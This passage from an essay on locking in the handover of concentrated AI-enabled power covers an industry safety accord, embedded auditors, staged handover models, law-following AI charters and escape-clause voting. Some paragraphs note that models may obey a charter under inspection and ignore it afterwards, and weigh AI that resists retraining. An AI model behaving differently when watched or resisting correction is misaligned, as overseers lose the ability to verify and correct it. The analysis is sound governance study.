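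OpenAI linked the programme to the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access, a pledge OpenAI didn't mention. He also credits OpenAI with voluntarily inviting credible assessors. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It may do so, but for now OpenAI itself has decided how much of its promise to carry out, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

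The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check their controls, work with an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies later agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

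Voluntary promises can still have some legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that they can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. Existing law can also penalise a company without its agreement. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". None of this would compel anyone to share power, since the promises and the lawsuit are about safety.

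Auditors have to be in place early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Similarly, an auditor who arrives in 2035 may find that the holder finished preparing to keep power years before.

Auditors also need enough time and good tools. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the attack had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered these much less reliable than human researchers. Auditors of a more capable system would probably depend on AI even more, and would need AI that the holder could not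 tamper with.

### Handing over in steps

Transferring power in steps lets the recipients gain experience and show that they can govern. Each step also gives them more power to punish a refusal to hand over the rest, though the first steps may be the hardest to secure.

Suppose, for simplicity, that refusing to give up any more gains the holder 14 units multiplied by the share of control they still have, s. The recipients can impose a loss of 20 units multiplied by their own share, 1 − s. The holder refuses if

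14s > 20(1 − s), that is, if s is above about 0.59.

A holder who starts with all the power therefore never takes the first step. But if the recipients start with at least 42% of it, the holder prefers to complete the handover, and this preference grows stronger with each step. So a gradual handover works best when the holder never had all the power.

A staged handover can also fail if each side must act before it can trust the other. *Designing Treaties with Adversaries*, a newsletter article, blames this kind of design for the failure of the Agreed Framework, the 1994 nuclear agreement between the United States and North Korea. Others blame bad faith, and one failed agreement isn't enough to show which explanation is right. The steps of a handover could at least be small enough that neither side loses much if the other stops.

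Sharing control of AI also differs from sharing votes because software can be copied. A holder who gives the assembly a working system and secretly keeps a copy has given up much less than it seems.

### AI that follows a charter

Large projects have usually needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse to help with a plainly illegal seizure of power. AI that obeys only its owner would remove this obstacle. Designing AI agents to obey human laws, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes, could restore it. *Law-Following AI 1* defines such a system as one that follows a set of human rules whether or not the person it works for wants it to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them any government power.

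The proposal would place legal duties on the AI itself, without giving it the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. A charter for temporary concentration could therefore order the holder of power to leave and also forbid the AI to take orders from the old holder after 1 January 2035.

*Law-Following AI 3* suggests terms that would make the deal between the two companies more credible. Each company would use only law-following AI, instruct it to treat the agreement as binding, and let a neutral inspector check it under a duty of confidentiality. Neither could use AI in a legal dispute unless the other had free and equal access to the same technology. If a term was ambiguous, the AI and its owner would have to accept the more restrictive reading. This last rule suits a handover because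 a holder who wants to keep power will look for ambiguities.

A law-following AI would follow unjust laws too. A commenter on the post points out that such an AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews to the Nazis. It is also unclear whose law an AI should follow when it works in several countries. And a holder who controls the legislature could legalise staying in power, so the charter would have to be beyond the holder's power to amend.

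Checking that the AI follows the charter is also hard. Apollo's work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour, so a model might obey the charter during an inspection and ignore it afterwards. The holder might also retrain the AI. An AI that resisted all retraining would prevent this, but nobody could correct its mistakes. Requiring several parties to approve any retraining seems safer.

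### When the plan turns out to be mistaken

The main objection to binding is that the plan may be wrong. Suppose that when the handover falls due, there is some chance that a faction has captured the assembly, so that handing over is worth only 20. If this chance is m, an unbreakable plan is worth

20 + 30 × r(1 − 0.3m).

This is more than 48 only if m is below about 11%. A planner who thinks capture is more likely than that would rather never take control than have to hand it over regardless.

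O'Keefe distinguishes three reasons agreements about advanced AI may go wrong. People may not know which of several possible futures will happen, may not know what the possibilities are, or may find the future unfamiliar even if they can predict it. They can plan in detail for the first problem, but not for the others. So O'Keefe recommends postponing some binding decisions and setting standards for them in advance.

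One way to bind the holder of power to the handover is to list the conditions that would postpone it. A finding by independent investigators that bribery had affected a third of the assembly's seats would be easier to verify than a condition such as "when it is safe". But a precise list will miss things nobody foresaw, so contracts often include broader standards as well.

Contract and treaty law show how narrow those standards can be. In one of O'Keefe's examples, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran, and war then closes the Suez Canal. The voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000, but the shipowner must still complete it. The shipowner would be excused if rebels in a civil war threatened to sink every arriving ship. Under treaty law, a country can be excused only if a change that nobody foresaw radically transforms what it still has to do, and only if its own breach did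 not cause that change. O'Keefe cites a reviewer who found that no country had ever won a court case with this argument.

Under a similar rule, a holder who had undermined the assembly could not use its weakness as an excuse. O'Keefe also describes the economic argument that losses from unexpected events should fall on whoever was better able to prevent or insure against them. The holder will usually be better able than the public to prepare the assembly, so an unprepared assembly should rarely justify delay.

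Someone still has to judge whether the standard has been met. One option is to let the holder keep power only if a supermajority of independent people agrees. Suppose five people vote on whether to release the holder from the handover, and a holder who is released keeps power permanently. There is a 20% chance that a faction has captured the assembly. Each person has an 80% chance of voting for release if it has, and a 30% chance of doing so without good reason.

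| Votes needed to release the holder | Chance of release without good reason | Chance of release if a faction has captured the assembly | Value of taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | nearly 100% | 47.10 |
| 3 | 16% | 94% | 48.19 |
| 4 | 3% | 74% | 48.13 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 33% | 47.25 |
| No release possible | 0% | 0% | 46.51 |

Declining is worth 48, so the cautious planner takes control only if release needs three or four of the five votes. The holder is released too easily if fewer votes are needed, and the plan is too hard to correct if more are needed. These figures assume that the five decide independently. If the holder appoints or can threaten them, they may release the holder as readily without a good reason as with one.

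A release could also last only a year, which would give others time to repair the assembly before the five vote again. If the votes were independent and release needed three of them, a holder with no good reason would win release three years in a row less than 1% of the time. The chance is probably higher in practice, because someone who has agreed to a delay once is likely to agree again, and the holder has another year to persuade the rest.
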